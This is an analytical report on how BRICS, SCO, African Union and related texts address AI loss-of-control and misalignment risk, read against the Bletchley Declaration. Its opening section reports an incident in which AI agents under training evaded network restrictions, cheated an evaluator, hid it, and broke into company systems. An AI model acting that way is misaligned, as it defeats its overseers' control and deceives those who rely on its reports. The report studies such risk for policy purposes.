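# Loss-of-control and alignment risks in the AI documents of BRICS, the SCO, the African Union, ASEAN, China and Russia

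## What loss of control means and how to look for it in a diplomatic text

Loss of control is a situation in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. A closely related idea is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised versions of this worry in the early decades of computing. Governments took it up diplomatically in November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

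BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have all issued texts on AI, and China and Russia also have their own strategies, rules and expert literature. If these governments have the same hazard in mind, whatever they call it, an international agreement could build on that. If they mean something else by "control" or "safety", a jointly signed text may only hide the difference. Telling the two cases apart requires fairly exact definitions and some familiarity with how diplomats write.

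### The hazard and its neighbours

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which general-purpose AI is no longer under "anyone's control" and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Control here means the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by halting it. The definition had unusually broad international input. Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria nominated experts to the report's advisory panel, but Russia is not on the panel's list of countries.

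Other definitions have a lower threshold. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, gives a similar definition in its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A company that could not stop its own system for a weekend would have lost control under the European and UN definitions, but under that of Bengio and colleagues only if regaining control were extremely expensive. Diplomatic texts hardly ever specify a threshold, so any of these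 definitions is enough to identify the hazard in them.

The nearest thing to a real example of loss of control happened between May and July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes how OpenAI was training and testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, on cybersecurity work. The agents got around network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps. People stopped the activity, so it fell short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. The panel treats it as a warning about one possible route to loss of control, and adds that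 stopping these agents does not guarantee that people can keep control of more capable ones.

Misalignment can look much more harmless. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The researchers had wanted it to collect the coin, but it had learned to go to a location. This was misalignment without loss of control. According to Bengio and colleagues, a harmful tendency leads to loss of control only if the system is also capable enough to undermine human control and the people who deploy it give it the access and opportunity to do so.

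The same documents also cover misuse, accidents and bias, which are easy to confuse with these risks. Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with AI, such as fraud using a cloned voice. In an interview for UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, distinguished harm by malicious users from harm that AI causes "on its own", and said that science cannot rule out a catastrophe of either kind as AI grows more capable. An accident, in the ordinary sense, is a failure at the task, as when a car's cameras miss a pedestrian in fog. Bias is a pattern of unfair results, as when a hiring program marks down applicants from one ethnic group. Bengio and colleagues treat unreliable performance separately from loss of control, and they left bias out of the 2026 edition after covering it in 2025.

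The boundaries of loss of control are not sharp. Someone could deliberately instruct an AI system to escape control, which would be both misuse and loss of control. People could also hand over so many decisions that they no longer steer their own institutions, even though no machine resists them. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control and mostly set it aside. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. It also criticizes writers on the subject for seldom defining control, a criticism that applies even more to diplomats.

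Experts also disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A government that leaves the risk out of a text may therefore have considered it and judged it unlikely.

### The organisations and their drafting rules

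BRICS is a group of large emerging economies with no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa formed its core. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates joined in 2024, and Indonesia joined in 2025. Brazil, which chaired the group in 2025, also counted Saudi Arabia as a member, but the Saudi government has been less definite. The leaders agree a declaration by consensus at their annual summit, which commits them politically but not legally.

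The SCO is a security and economic organisation of ten states: China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Iran, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Under its 2002 charter, members make decisions without a vote, and a decision stands if no member objects. The charter is a treaty, but the declarations that heads of state issue under it are political statements.

The African Union has 55 member states, far more than any of the other three organizations. Its Assembly of heads of state decides by consensus, or by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. African Union treaties bind the states that ratify them, but continental strategies are non-binding guidance.

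ASEAN has eleven members: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam and, since October 2025, Timor-Leste. Its charter makes consultation and consensus the basic rule for decisions. ASEAN can conclude binding agreements, but its guides on AI are voluntary.

Consensus favours vague wording because any delegation can block a phrase it strongly objects to. A phrase such as "human control" is likely to survive because delegations worried about autonomous weapons, foreign software or runaway AI can each read it as covering their concern. Drafters also tend to reuse sentences from earlier declarations because their governments have already cleared them.

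Western diplomacy works the same way. Before the 2025 Paris AI summit, the United States reportedly made it a condition that the statement not mention existential risk, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI.

If a consensus text plainly describes loss of control, every member has at least tolerated the description. An omission is harder to interpret, because a single objection may have kept the subject out, or nobody may have raised it.

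### Four readings and a test

A reader can classify a passage by asking what the hazard is, who or what causes it, and what remedy the drafters want. The answers lead to one of four readings.

| Reading | Hazard | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised | AI acting outside human control, or pursuing something nobody intended | The AI system itself | Usually aimed at the system: testing for dangerous abilities, means of shutting it down, research on alignment |
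| Translated | Not described, though a term such as "human control" or "controllability" implies one | Left open | The term itself, seldom with a method |
| Replaced | Economic or political harm from advanced AI: unequal access, lost jobs, dependence on foreign suppliers | States, companies or markets | Access to technology, training, national control over data and infrastructure |
| Absent | Nothing that can fairly be read as loss of control or misalignment | Varies | Varies |

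The concerns covered by the label "replaced" are real. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the UN's 2026 dialogue on AI governance, told UN News that developing countries fear being left behind so fast that they may never catch up. A declaration about that fear addresses a serious problem, and the label means only that the problem is not loss of control. A document that warns only of fraud, terrorism, bias or breaches of privacy counts as "absent", since none of these is loss of control.

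Cause is the awkward question of the three. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) examines the same OpenAI incident as the UN panel but attributes it to a failure of corporate oversight, which existing liability law could address. It argues that the panel has made company misconduct look like a technical puzzle. A government could share that view and still fear that agents will escape their operators' control. A text that blames a company therefore counts as recognising the hazard if it describes agents escaping the company's control. A text that complains only that a few companies hold too much power does not count, because it describes a different hazard.

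When a passage is ambiguous, the measures it proposes often show which kind of control is meant. Suppose a declaration calls for "controllable AI" without explaining the term. If the next clause proposes emergency shutdown procedures, the term probably refers to the system's own behaviour. A clause about domestic chips and data centres suggests control by the state instead. Each reading applies to a passage rather than a whole document, so a long strategy can contain more than one.

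### The Bletchley Declaration as a benchmark

The UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) as the outcome of its 2023 summit. The fourth paragraph concerns frontier AI, meaning roughly the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It attributes substantial risks to two separate sources, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The previous paragraph covers bias, privacy and fairness as matters for AI in general.

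The declaration describes the hazard softly but clearly enough. "Issues of control" is milder than "loss of control", and the text contains no scenario in which people fail to regain control. But it links control to alignment and mentions "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It places the cause at least partly in the systems, whose capabilities the signatories say are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict. As remedies, the signatories want developers of frontier AI to test and evaluate their systems, and to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and mitigate dangerous capabilities, in particular "to prevent misuse and issues of control". The passage counts as recognised because its hazard, cause and remedies are all consistent with loss of control.

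The declaration recognises the risk in hedged terms. It says that risks "may" arise and that governments will act "as appropriate" and according to national circumstances. The signatories single out cybersecurity and biotechnology for special concern, but in both fields misuse is at least as obvious a worry as loss of control. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, points out that the declaration placed no new requirements on anyone.

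The list of participants is what makes the text useful for comparison. It names 28 countries and the European Union, with New Zealand joining in October 2024. Sixteen of the original countries are non-Western if the West means Europe, North America and Australasia: Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Set against today's memberships, the coverage is patchy:

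- BRICS: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, plus Saudi Arabia if one counts it
- SCO: China and India
- African Union: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda
- ASEAN: Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore

Russia, South Africa and Iran are not on the list. But the list names the countries represented at the summit, so a missing name does not mean that a government read the text and rejected it.

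Later texts from the countries that did take part can be compared with the Bletchley Declaration. China, India and Brazil have already accepted its sentence about control and alignment. If a BRICS declaration lacks one, the other members, the setting or a change of priorities are more likely explanations than unfamiliarity with the idea. The Bletchley Declaration also welcomes help for developing countries to build AI capacity and close the "development gap", which shows that a text can address both this hazard and development.

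### One word for safety and security

Language adds a complication because Chinese and Russian each use one word, *anquan* and *bezopasnost* respectively, for both safety and security. The online dictionary diqt glosses the Russian word as "safety / security". English-speaking engineers generally distinguish the two. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as protection from unintentional harm and security as protection from intentional harm. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, instead borrows a distinction from the researchers Bloomfield and Rushby, in which safety concerns what a system may do to its surroundings and security concerns what the surroundings may do to the system. Misalignment is a safety problem under either definition.

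Zhao writes that Chinese engineers know the difference between safety and security but have to work it out from context each time, because the vocabulary has no fixed way to mark it. He opens with the British AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 as its mission shifted towards national security and crime. A Chinese translation using *anquan* in both names would show no change. He proposes reserving *anquan* for safety and using *anbao*, a word associated with guards and protection, for security. Official names and laws would stay as they are, so government texts will remain ambiguous for a while.

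A translator into English has to choose between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*, and the choice can mislead. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) renders a Chinese think tank's white paper as being about AI "security", in a passage that mentions Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and the opinions of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. An English reader skimming for AI safety could easily miss it. A reader can also make the opposite mistake and see safety where the speaker meant security. Senior Chinese leaders have long called for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Sheehan concludes from the context that for years they mostly meant national security and sovereign control over the technology, though the phrase sounds like a demand for technical safety. He writes "safety/security" wherever the Chinese is ambiguous.

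The problem in Russian is older than AI. Multitran, another online dictionary, gives the same Russian term for "nuclear security" and "nuclear safety and security", even though it also lists definitions from the International Atomic Energy Agency that distinguish preventing accidents from preventing theft and sabotage. Nuclear diplomats have at least worked on a common vocabulary. The P5 Working Group (2022), made up of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, agreed by consensus on a glossary of nuclear terms that includes a chapter on safety and security.

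Of the four organisations, the SCO is the most exposed to confusion between "safety" and "security", because its official languages are Russian and Chinese, which each use one word for both. When the English version of an SCO text calls for "AI security", readers can tell only from the surrounding sentences whether the danger comes from attackers, foreign governments or the AI system.

### What an agreed text is evidence of

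A declaration is good evidence of what governments were willing to say together in public on a given date. The countries attending the Bletchley summit agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, but the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) is a statement by the United Kingdom as host, and its wording should not be read as the position of China or Brazil. Nor should an expert paper from Moscow or Beijing be read as the position of its government, however well connected its author.

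The wording of a diplomatic text is weak evidence of what a government privately believes. Sheehan notes that Chinese officials had repeatedly worried about being excluded from international rule-making on AI, so signing at Bletchley helped them stay involved whether or not they shared the concern about frontier AI. He thought it was impossible at the time to tell whether their concern was real or tactical. Wording is even weaker evidence of conduct. A government can sign a sentence about alignment and fund no research on it, or test its models carefully at home while its diplomats talk only about access to chips. Judging conduct would require budgets, test results and enforcement records, which summit declarations do not contain.

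## Leaders' declarations: BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation

At their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, BRICS leaders agreed the *BRICS Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. It has a preamble and 21 titled paragraphs, most of them about access to technology, data, markets, jobs and the role of the United Nations. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, summarised it as four pillars: a central role for the UN, regulated markets with fair access to technology, sustainable development, and ethical, trustworthy AI. One paragraph does not fit neatly under any of these. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

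At least five of the governments that issued the statement had attended the Bletchley summit twenty months earlier and accepted its sentence about control and alignment. The AGI paragraph does not repeat that sentence, though it would have been a natural place to do so.

### The AGI paragraph

The paragraph has a title and two sentences. The title calls for "a prudent approach" towards AGI, so a reader who knows the debate on loss of control will expect the sentences to name the danger that requires prudence.

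In the first sentence, the leaders call for ethical research on AGI and its responsible and trusted deployment, "with a view to helping accelerate economic growth", especially in emerging markets and developing countries. The sentence names no hazard. The leaders make clear that they want the benefits of AGI, and they set no test or threshold that a developer would have to pass before building it.

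In the second sentence, the leaders warn that if AGI is "concentrated in the hands of a few actors", it could worsen inequality and create "new forms of technological dependence", which would hold back sustainable development. This hazard is economic and political, and its cause is the concentration of AGI by companies and states. The leaders propose no explicit remedy, but their warning implies that AGI should be spread more widely. The hazard, cause and implied remedy all place the paragraph under "replaced".

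That implied remedy would do little about loss of control. A system that evades its operators is dangerous however many companies can build one, and more developers means more chances for a mistake. The leaders make a version of the counter-argument in a different paragraph, where they encourage open-source development partly so that outside researchers can "scrutinize, audit, and contribute to" safe systems. More outside scrutiny may well find more faults, but nobody can recall a model once it is published, and the leaders do not discuss how to weigh the two effects.

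The Bletchley Declaration describes a control problem in relation to the most capable models of 2023, without mentioning AGI. Oddly, the BRICS leaders mentioned AGI, a more powerful technology, but not the problem of controlling it.

Unequal access was the main theme of the Rio summit's AI work, and the paragraph reflects this. D'Auria's report on the statement for the Brazilian presidency's BRICS website began with the right of all countries to benefit from AI, develop it and use it. A year later, the BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026) opened a joint statement with the same complaint, that AI capability "remains concentrated in a few countries and firms". The academies' statement, also about AI for sustainable development, is useful evidence because scientists drafted it.

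### Human authority, long-term risks and misuse

The Rio statement comes closest to discussing human control of AI in a paragraph titled "Public Interest Comes First". The leaders promise a "harmonious human-machine relationship, with ultimate authority and oversight from humans", in which AI remains a tool for extending human abilities. They also promise to prioritise human supervision, transparency in AI decision-making and accountability.

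The passage counts as "translated" because it implies a threat to human authority without saying what the threat is. Several hazards would fit, such as a bank's algorithm rejecting loan applicants with no employee able to overrule it, or a laboratory's AI agents disabling their own monitoring. The neighbouring paragraphs suggest a hazard like the bank's, since they deal with discriminatory bias and with fake images and text, while AGI comes later under another heading.

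The word "authority" also matters, because authority is a right to decide, whereas control, as Bengio and colleagues define it, is an ability to influence what a system does. A company can keep full legal authority over a system that its engineers cannot stop. Elsewhere in the statement, the leaders endorse UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, whose equivalent principle is that an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability. If the BRICS drafters had that principle in mind, they were thinking mainly about who is accountable for a decision.

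Narendra Modi's remarks at the same summit fit this milder reading. In *PM's statement during the BRICS session*, Modi (2025) said that India sees AI "as a tool to enhance human values and capabilities". The risks he raised were inauthentic content and misuse.

Two paragraphs later, under the title "Safety and Trust must be Inherent to AI Systems", the leaders say countries must address "both immediate and long-term risks". AI researchers often use "long-term risks" to mean loss of control or human extinction, but diplomats can just as well use it to mean unemployment or the decline of a national industry. The leaders give no example and leave the response to "national policies and security considerations".

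The leaders are specific only about malicious use. They write that AI systems should be designed so that people can detect and prevent misuse "such as fraud, computer attacks, cybercrimes, or data manipulation". The Bletchley signatories had named both misuse and unintended issues of control, but of these two risks the BRICS safety paragraph includes only misuse. This is a bigger departure from Bletchley than the AGI paragraph, because here the leaders were writing explicitly about safety and chose which danger to illustrate. The reference to long-term risks has too little detail to count as more than "translated", and the sentences about misuse count as "absent".

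A paragraph on education comes closer to loss of control, though probably by accident. The leaders worry that "excessive reliance" on AI may affect people's cognition and decision-making. Across a whole society, such reliance would resemble what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI. The leaders apply the idea to teachers and learners, and they propose remedies better suited to schools than to AI laboratories: digital literacy and "a strong sense of intellectual autonomy".

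All of these passages exclude military AI, since the preamble states that the guidelines "strictly refer to the use of AI in the non-military domain". The leaders therefore promised nothing about human authority over military systems, where a machine's mistake could kill people fastest. Elsewhere in diplomacy, "human control" often refers to autonomous weapons, but here the promise of ultimate human authority has to be about civilian systems. This slightly strengthens the case for reading it as a statement about powerful general-purpose models, nearly all of which are civilian products.

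### The BRICS line before and after Rio

BRICS leaders came closer to naming loss of control three years before Rio, when the group had five members. Their Beijing Declaration of June 2022 includes "singularity" in a list of concerns about AI, alongside privacy, bias, employment and others. The word usually refers to a hypothetical point after which machines improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer predict or direct the result. The declaration does not explain it, so it counts as "translated" at most. But "singularity" has far fewer meanings unrelated to loss of control than "human authority" does, and the Rio statement does not use it, despite having much more space to discuss risks.

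At the 2023 summit in Johannesburg, Xi Jinping called for AI that is more secure, reliable, controllable and equitable. "Controllable" is another ambiguous term. It may mean that the state controls the technology, as Sheehan argues about the same vocabulary in Chinese domestic politics.

The main text of the 2025 summit, BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), has one paragraph on AI. In it the leaders call AI a "milestone opportunity" for development and say that its global governance should "mitigate potential risks" and meet the needs of all countries. They mention specific risks, AGI and human authority only in the separate statement. In September 2025 the foreign ministers of BRICS (2025) reaffirmed their commitment to implementing the summit's decisions, including that statement.

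The next substantial BRICS text on AI is the *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026). India issued it as chair after the foreign ministers met in New Delhi in May 2026 and could not agree on a joint statement because of differences over the war involving Iran. Footnotes record that a member had reservations about parts of the paragraphs on Gaza and the Red Sea. The AI paragraph has no such footnote, so AI was probably not a contentious subject.

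In that paragraph the ministers call AI an "immense opportunity" and list aims for international cooperation. The list begins with access to AI resources and the technology's "safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability", continues with energy efficiency, science, trustworthy technology and economic growth, and ends with "mitigating potential risks". The ministers mention neither AGI nor human authority, but they commit to implementing the 2025 statement, which mentions both.

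The ministers named specific risks in other paragraphs. One covers job displacement and inequality. Another, on digital threats, lists malicious software, cybercrime, disinformation, hate speech and deepfakes, all of which need a person with bad intentions. Taken by itself, the AI paragraph counts as "absent" on loss of control, since "potential risks" could mean anything.

### New Delhi, September 2026

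The leaders adopted the New Delhi Declaration on 12 September 2026. Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026) reports that they did so after negotiations over differences between Iran and the United Arab Emirates.

The full declaration is public in English, in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), as well as in Chinese. There is also an official Chinese abridgement, People's Daily Online's *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（摘要）* (2026). Its passage on AI has three sentences:

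- AI offers great opportunities for economic growth and sustainable development.
- Using AI for growth and social well-being is essential to a fair and prosperous future for all countries, particularly those of the Global South.
- The leaders acknowledge the contribution of the World AI Conference and its high-level meeting in Shanghai.

*BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026), an abridged English report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, includes only the sentence about opportunity. It does not mention AGI or human control.

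The abridged text cannot show that the full declaration left a topic out, and its editors seem to have cut something. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, the columnist Mithun MK (2026) writes that the declaration called for safety and security and recognised AI risks, but the abridged AI passage mentions none of this. The missing words may well come from the foreign ministers' paragraph of May, which makes general references of this kind to safety and risk. The surviving sentences closely match that paragraph, including the "immense" opportunity and the acknowledgement of Shanghai, so the leaders probably adopted most of it.

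Going by the abridgement and press accounts, the New Delhi Declaration has no separate paragraph on AGI and mentions risk only in general terms. It would therefore count as "absent". This classification is provisional because it is not based on the full text, and the editors could have cut a phrase about human control.

The AI passage has moved since the Rio declaration, where it closed the section on reforming global governance. In the full Chinese text of the New Delhi declaration, Xinhua's *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（全文）* (2026), the governance section runs from paragraph 7 to paragraph 22 and does not include AI. The abridgement places AI under economic growth, after undersea cables and research on future networks. Drafters move paragraphs for many reasons, but this move is consistent with the AI content that remains in the abridgement.

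The day after the adoption, South African President Cyril Ramaphosa raised the risk of humans losing control of AI, which the Rio statement had not. In *Statement by His Excellency President Cyril Ramaphosa* (2026), he said that the companies building the most powerful systems are themselves warning of systems "whose capabilities may become difficult for human beings to control". He named this separately from cyber operations, biological weapons, mass surveillance and lost jobs. He added that the world must never let technology move beyond "our capacity to understand it, supervise it and control it".

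As a remedy, South Africa proposed that BRICS set up an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI. Ramaphosa wanted to back it with human-control principles, compulsory reporting of serious incidents, and safeguards that grow stronger as capability increases. The hazard, cause and remedies all match, so the speech counts as "recognised". It is also more specific than the Bletchley Declaration about what should happen after an incident. South Africa was not on the Bletchley list of participants, so absence from that list proves little about a government's views.

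Ramaphosa spoke for only one member, and too late to affect the declaration. But his speech undermines one possible explanation of the BRICS wording, that developing countries see loss of control as a rich countries' preoccupation and a distraction from access. He asked for investment in "sovereign AI capacity" for developing economies in the same sentence as the human-control principles, treating the two demands as belonging together.

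MK criticises the summit from a similar position. He says that the leaders treated safety as one desirable outcome among several and did nothing to restrain development of the most advanced models, although the OpenAI agents' intrusion had become public two months earlier. He wants governments to agree on capability thresholds that trigger extra testing or a temporary halt. He also considers AGI too poorly defined to base policy on. The Rio statement is open to this objection because the leaders asked for prudence towards AGI without defining it.

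Neither the speech nor the column has visibly changed the tone of other BRICS bodies. When members' parliaments met in New Delhi in late October, they supported equitable access to AI for the Global South, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026). But a meeting of parliamentarians is a weak guide to what governments will negotiate.

China chairs BRICS in 2027 and will host the next summit, so its diplomats will write the first draft of the declaration. Some of their preferences are already visible. Xi used the New Delhi summit to propose BRICS cooperation on open-source AI, as MK notes, and China Daily's *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026) presents closing the development gap and the digital divide as main tasks for the group. China also hosts the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and its diplomats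 could reuse agreed language from that organization's founding treaty. In the Rio statement, the leaders said that they would "remain open to revisiting" their guidelines, and South Africa could ask them to do so.

### The SCO and information security

Members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation were writing about threats in "information space" long before they wrote about AI, and that older doctrine explains much of their current wording on AI.

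In 2006 the SCO's heads of state issued a statement on international information security, and in 2009 their governments signed a treaty on it in Yekaterinburg. An annex to the treaty lists six main threats: information weapons and information war; information terrorism; information crime; the use of a dominant position in information space to harm other states; the spread of information that damages other states' political systems or culture; and natural or man-made threats to the safe operation of information infrastructure. Each of the first five involves a state, group or person who means harm. The treaty also treats hostile content as a security threat, which Western cybersecurity engineers would usually regard as a separate subject.

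Several members took these ideas to the United Nations in a draft code of conduct for information security, first in 2011 and in revised form in 2015. A supply-chain clause in the 2015 version helps explain the word "controllable". It asks states to prevent others from exploiting technological dominance to undermine a state's "right to independent control" of information technology. The clause is about protecting a state's control from other states.

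AI came onto the SCO's agenda mainly as a subject for economic cooperation. In the Tianjin Declaration of September 2025, the heads of state affirmed that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and undertook to work together against risks and to improve the technology's safety, reliability and transparency. The practical measure is a roadmap, agreed in Chengdu earlier that year, for carrying out the members' programme of cooperation on AI development. The passage mostly counts as "replaced" because its emphasis on equal rights and joint development treats AI as a development issue. Its reference to safety could also mean security, an ambiguity that is usual in Russian and Chinese texts.

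The heads of state also issued a separate statement on AI at Tianjin. An English translation lists nine member states and omits India. This could be a translation error, or India may have declined to join. The SCO often accommodates dissent this way. For years, its declarations have named the members that support China's Belt and Road Initiative, and India is not among them. India did adopt the Tianjin Declaration, including its paragraph on AI. Even if India declined to join the separate statement, it probably didn't do so because of language about loss of control, since it had accepted such language at Bletchley.

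SCO members were more definite about the danger at Bishkek in September 2026, where they also agreed a memorandum on AI. The Bishkek Declaration refers to AI used against people, national security, territorial integrity and sovereignty. The phrase "used against" implies that someone is using the AI. "Territorial integrity" comes from the law on relations between states, and the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against it. A misaligned model might wreck a power grid, but people would not ordinarily call that an attack on the country's territorial integrity.

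The Bishkek declaration addresses the use of AI by a hostile state or group, much as the earlier Yekaterinburg text addressed the use of information weapons. Its wording on harm to people describes misuse. Its wording on sovereignty and territorial integrity is classed as "replaced", because the harm is political and comes from outside the state.

The doctrine could mislead its users if an AI system attacked something of its own accord. No human directed the individual steps when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A security service trained to look for a government behind every intrusion might spend the first days after such an attack searching for one. Such a case would fit better under the sixth threat in the Yekaterinburg annex, because a man-made disaster does not require a hostile actor. SCO members could put loss of control there without changing the rest of their doctrine, but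 the Bishkek wording suggests the opposite approach.

BRICS members have adopted some of the same vocabulary. In May 2026 their foreign ministers discussed a roadmap for cooperation on "security in the use of ICTs" (information and communications technologies) and mentioned respect for sovereignty and national security alongside it. China, Russia, India and Iran belong to both organisations. In the BRICS document, however, the paragraphs on ICT security are separate from the one on AI.

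### Whether human authority already covers loss of control

A defender of these texts could object that the four readings are too strict, and that the texts already cover loss of control in the broad form that a group of ten or eleven governments can agree on. On this view, a system that refuses to stop violates the principle that humans have "ultimate authority" over AI, whatever the drafters had in mind, and a system that nobody can control is not "controllable". Leaders' declarations state principles and leave the methods to officials. Five of the BRICS governments had also accepted the Bletchley sentence on control, and they are unlikely to have forgotten it when they wrote about AGI, human oversight and long-term risks in a single document.

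This argument is correct about what the text literally says. A negotiator who wanted BRICS support for rules on shutting down AI systems could cite the Rio statement, and another member would find it awkward to reply that human authority does not extend that far. The wording does not settle whether the leaders shared the concern. The best available evidence on that is the remedies they asked for.

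| Remedy | Where it appears | What it would do about a system that evades its operators |
|---|---|---|
| Human supervision | BRICS, 2025 | Helps as long as the supervisors can see what the system is doing and can stop it; the leaders do not say how |
| Transparency in AI decision-making | BRICS, 2025 | Could expose misalignment early if it covers the system's behaviour in testing as well as explanations for customers |
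| Independent audits | BRICS, 2025, for bias | Could be extended to dangerous behaviour, but the stated purpose is fairness |
| Design that reveals misuse | BRICS, 2025 | Catches malicious users; might miss a system that acts without one |
| Wider access and joint development | BRICS and SCO texts | Nothing directly, though more countries would be able to test models themselves |
| Scientific evaluation, incident reports, safeguards that rise with capability | Ramaphosa, 2026 | Addresses the problem directly |

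Some of the collective remedies would help a little, and supervision would help a good deal if the leaders specified what it involves. Brevity does not explain this omission, because the Rio statement is detailed where the leaders had a definite hazard in view. They want audits and risk-assessment standards to address bias, and tools that quickly flag false content to address disinformation. Their environmental concerns extend to water consumption and electronic waste. To protect human authority, they offer supervision, transparency and accountability, which are the standard remedies for unfair or unexplained decisions.

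The objection is even weaker for the SCO. The word "controllable" could cover the risk of a runaway system, but the SCO has traditionally treated control as something the state exercises, and the danger its members described at Bishkek comes from a human adversary.

Ramaphosa's proposal also counts against the generous reading. In September 2026, fourteen months after BRICS leaders had promised ultimate human authority, he asked the group for "meaningful human-control principles", so he evidently thought the promise was incomplete.

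## Regional strategies and guides: the African Union and ASEAN

The African Union's main text on AI is more than sixty pages long, and ASEAN has two substantial guides. These documents have room to list risks, assign tasks and advise officials or companies, so lack of space is a less plausible reason for an omission than it is in a summit declaration. If one of them lists electronic waste and copyright as risks but not loss of control, the organization probably did not consider loss of control a priority, or did not consider it at all.

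However, mentioning a risk in a strategy is weaker evidence of government concern than mentioning it in a declaration. Ministers may argue over every line of a two-page declaration, but they are unlikely to do so for a whole strategy. Officials, consultants and international agencies write most of a strategy, and a single expert can add a phrase that no government has thought about much. A mention is better evidence of concern if someone is also given the job of dealing with the risk.

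### The African Union's list of risks

The Executive Council, which consists of ministers from the member states, adopted the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra in July 2024. The African Union Commission, the organisation's secretariat, had prepared it with technical support from UNESCO and after online consultations that April. It covers the years 2025 to 2030. Its section on risks sorts them into four groups:

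- **Environmental risks:** carbon emissions, the fresh water that data centres need for cooling, and electronic waste
- **System-level risks:** bias and discrimination, and breaches of privacy
- **Structural risks:** wider gender gaps, lost jobs, unequal access to AI, and infringement of intellectual property
- **Risks to African values:** misinformation and hate speech, foreign influence on sovereignty and democracy, unlawful surveillance, and the misuse of indigenous knowledge

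None of these is loss of control or misalignment. "System-level risks" covers only bias and privacy, though a safety researcher would look there first because the label suggests faults in the AI system itself. Most of the list counts as "absent", but the entries on jobs, access and foreign influence count as "replaced" because they describe economic or political harm.

The African Union had reasons to focus on issues other than loss of control and alignment. According to its figures, Africa had 1.8% of the world's larger data centres in 2023, and only six African countries had a stand-alone AI strategy. Governments in that position have to start with electricity, data and training if they want to use AI at all.

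The drafters also defined AI in a way that leaves little room for misalignment. They describe systems that can, among other things, "operate autonomously" to achieve "a set of objectives identified by humans". Under this definition, AI systems pursue the objectives people set, which is what alignment researchers are trying to achieve.

The strategy uses the word "alignment" to mean support for development goals, rather than in its technical sense. A column headed "Artificial Intelligence Alignment" in one table lists ways AI could serve Agenda 2063, the African Union's long-term development plan.

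### Safety, autonomy and existential risk in the strategy

The strategy has a section called "Addressing AI Safety and Security". It opens with the demand that AI systems in Africa be safe and secure, meaning that "non-authorised and maleficent actors" cannot get into them, no data leaks out, and people quickly find and isolate any security breach. These conditions concern only security. The English text has separate words for safety and security, so vocabulary alone does not explain the habit of treating safety as protection from attackers.

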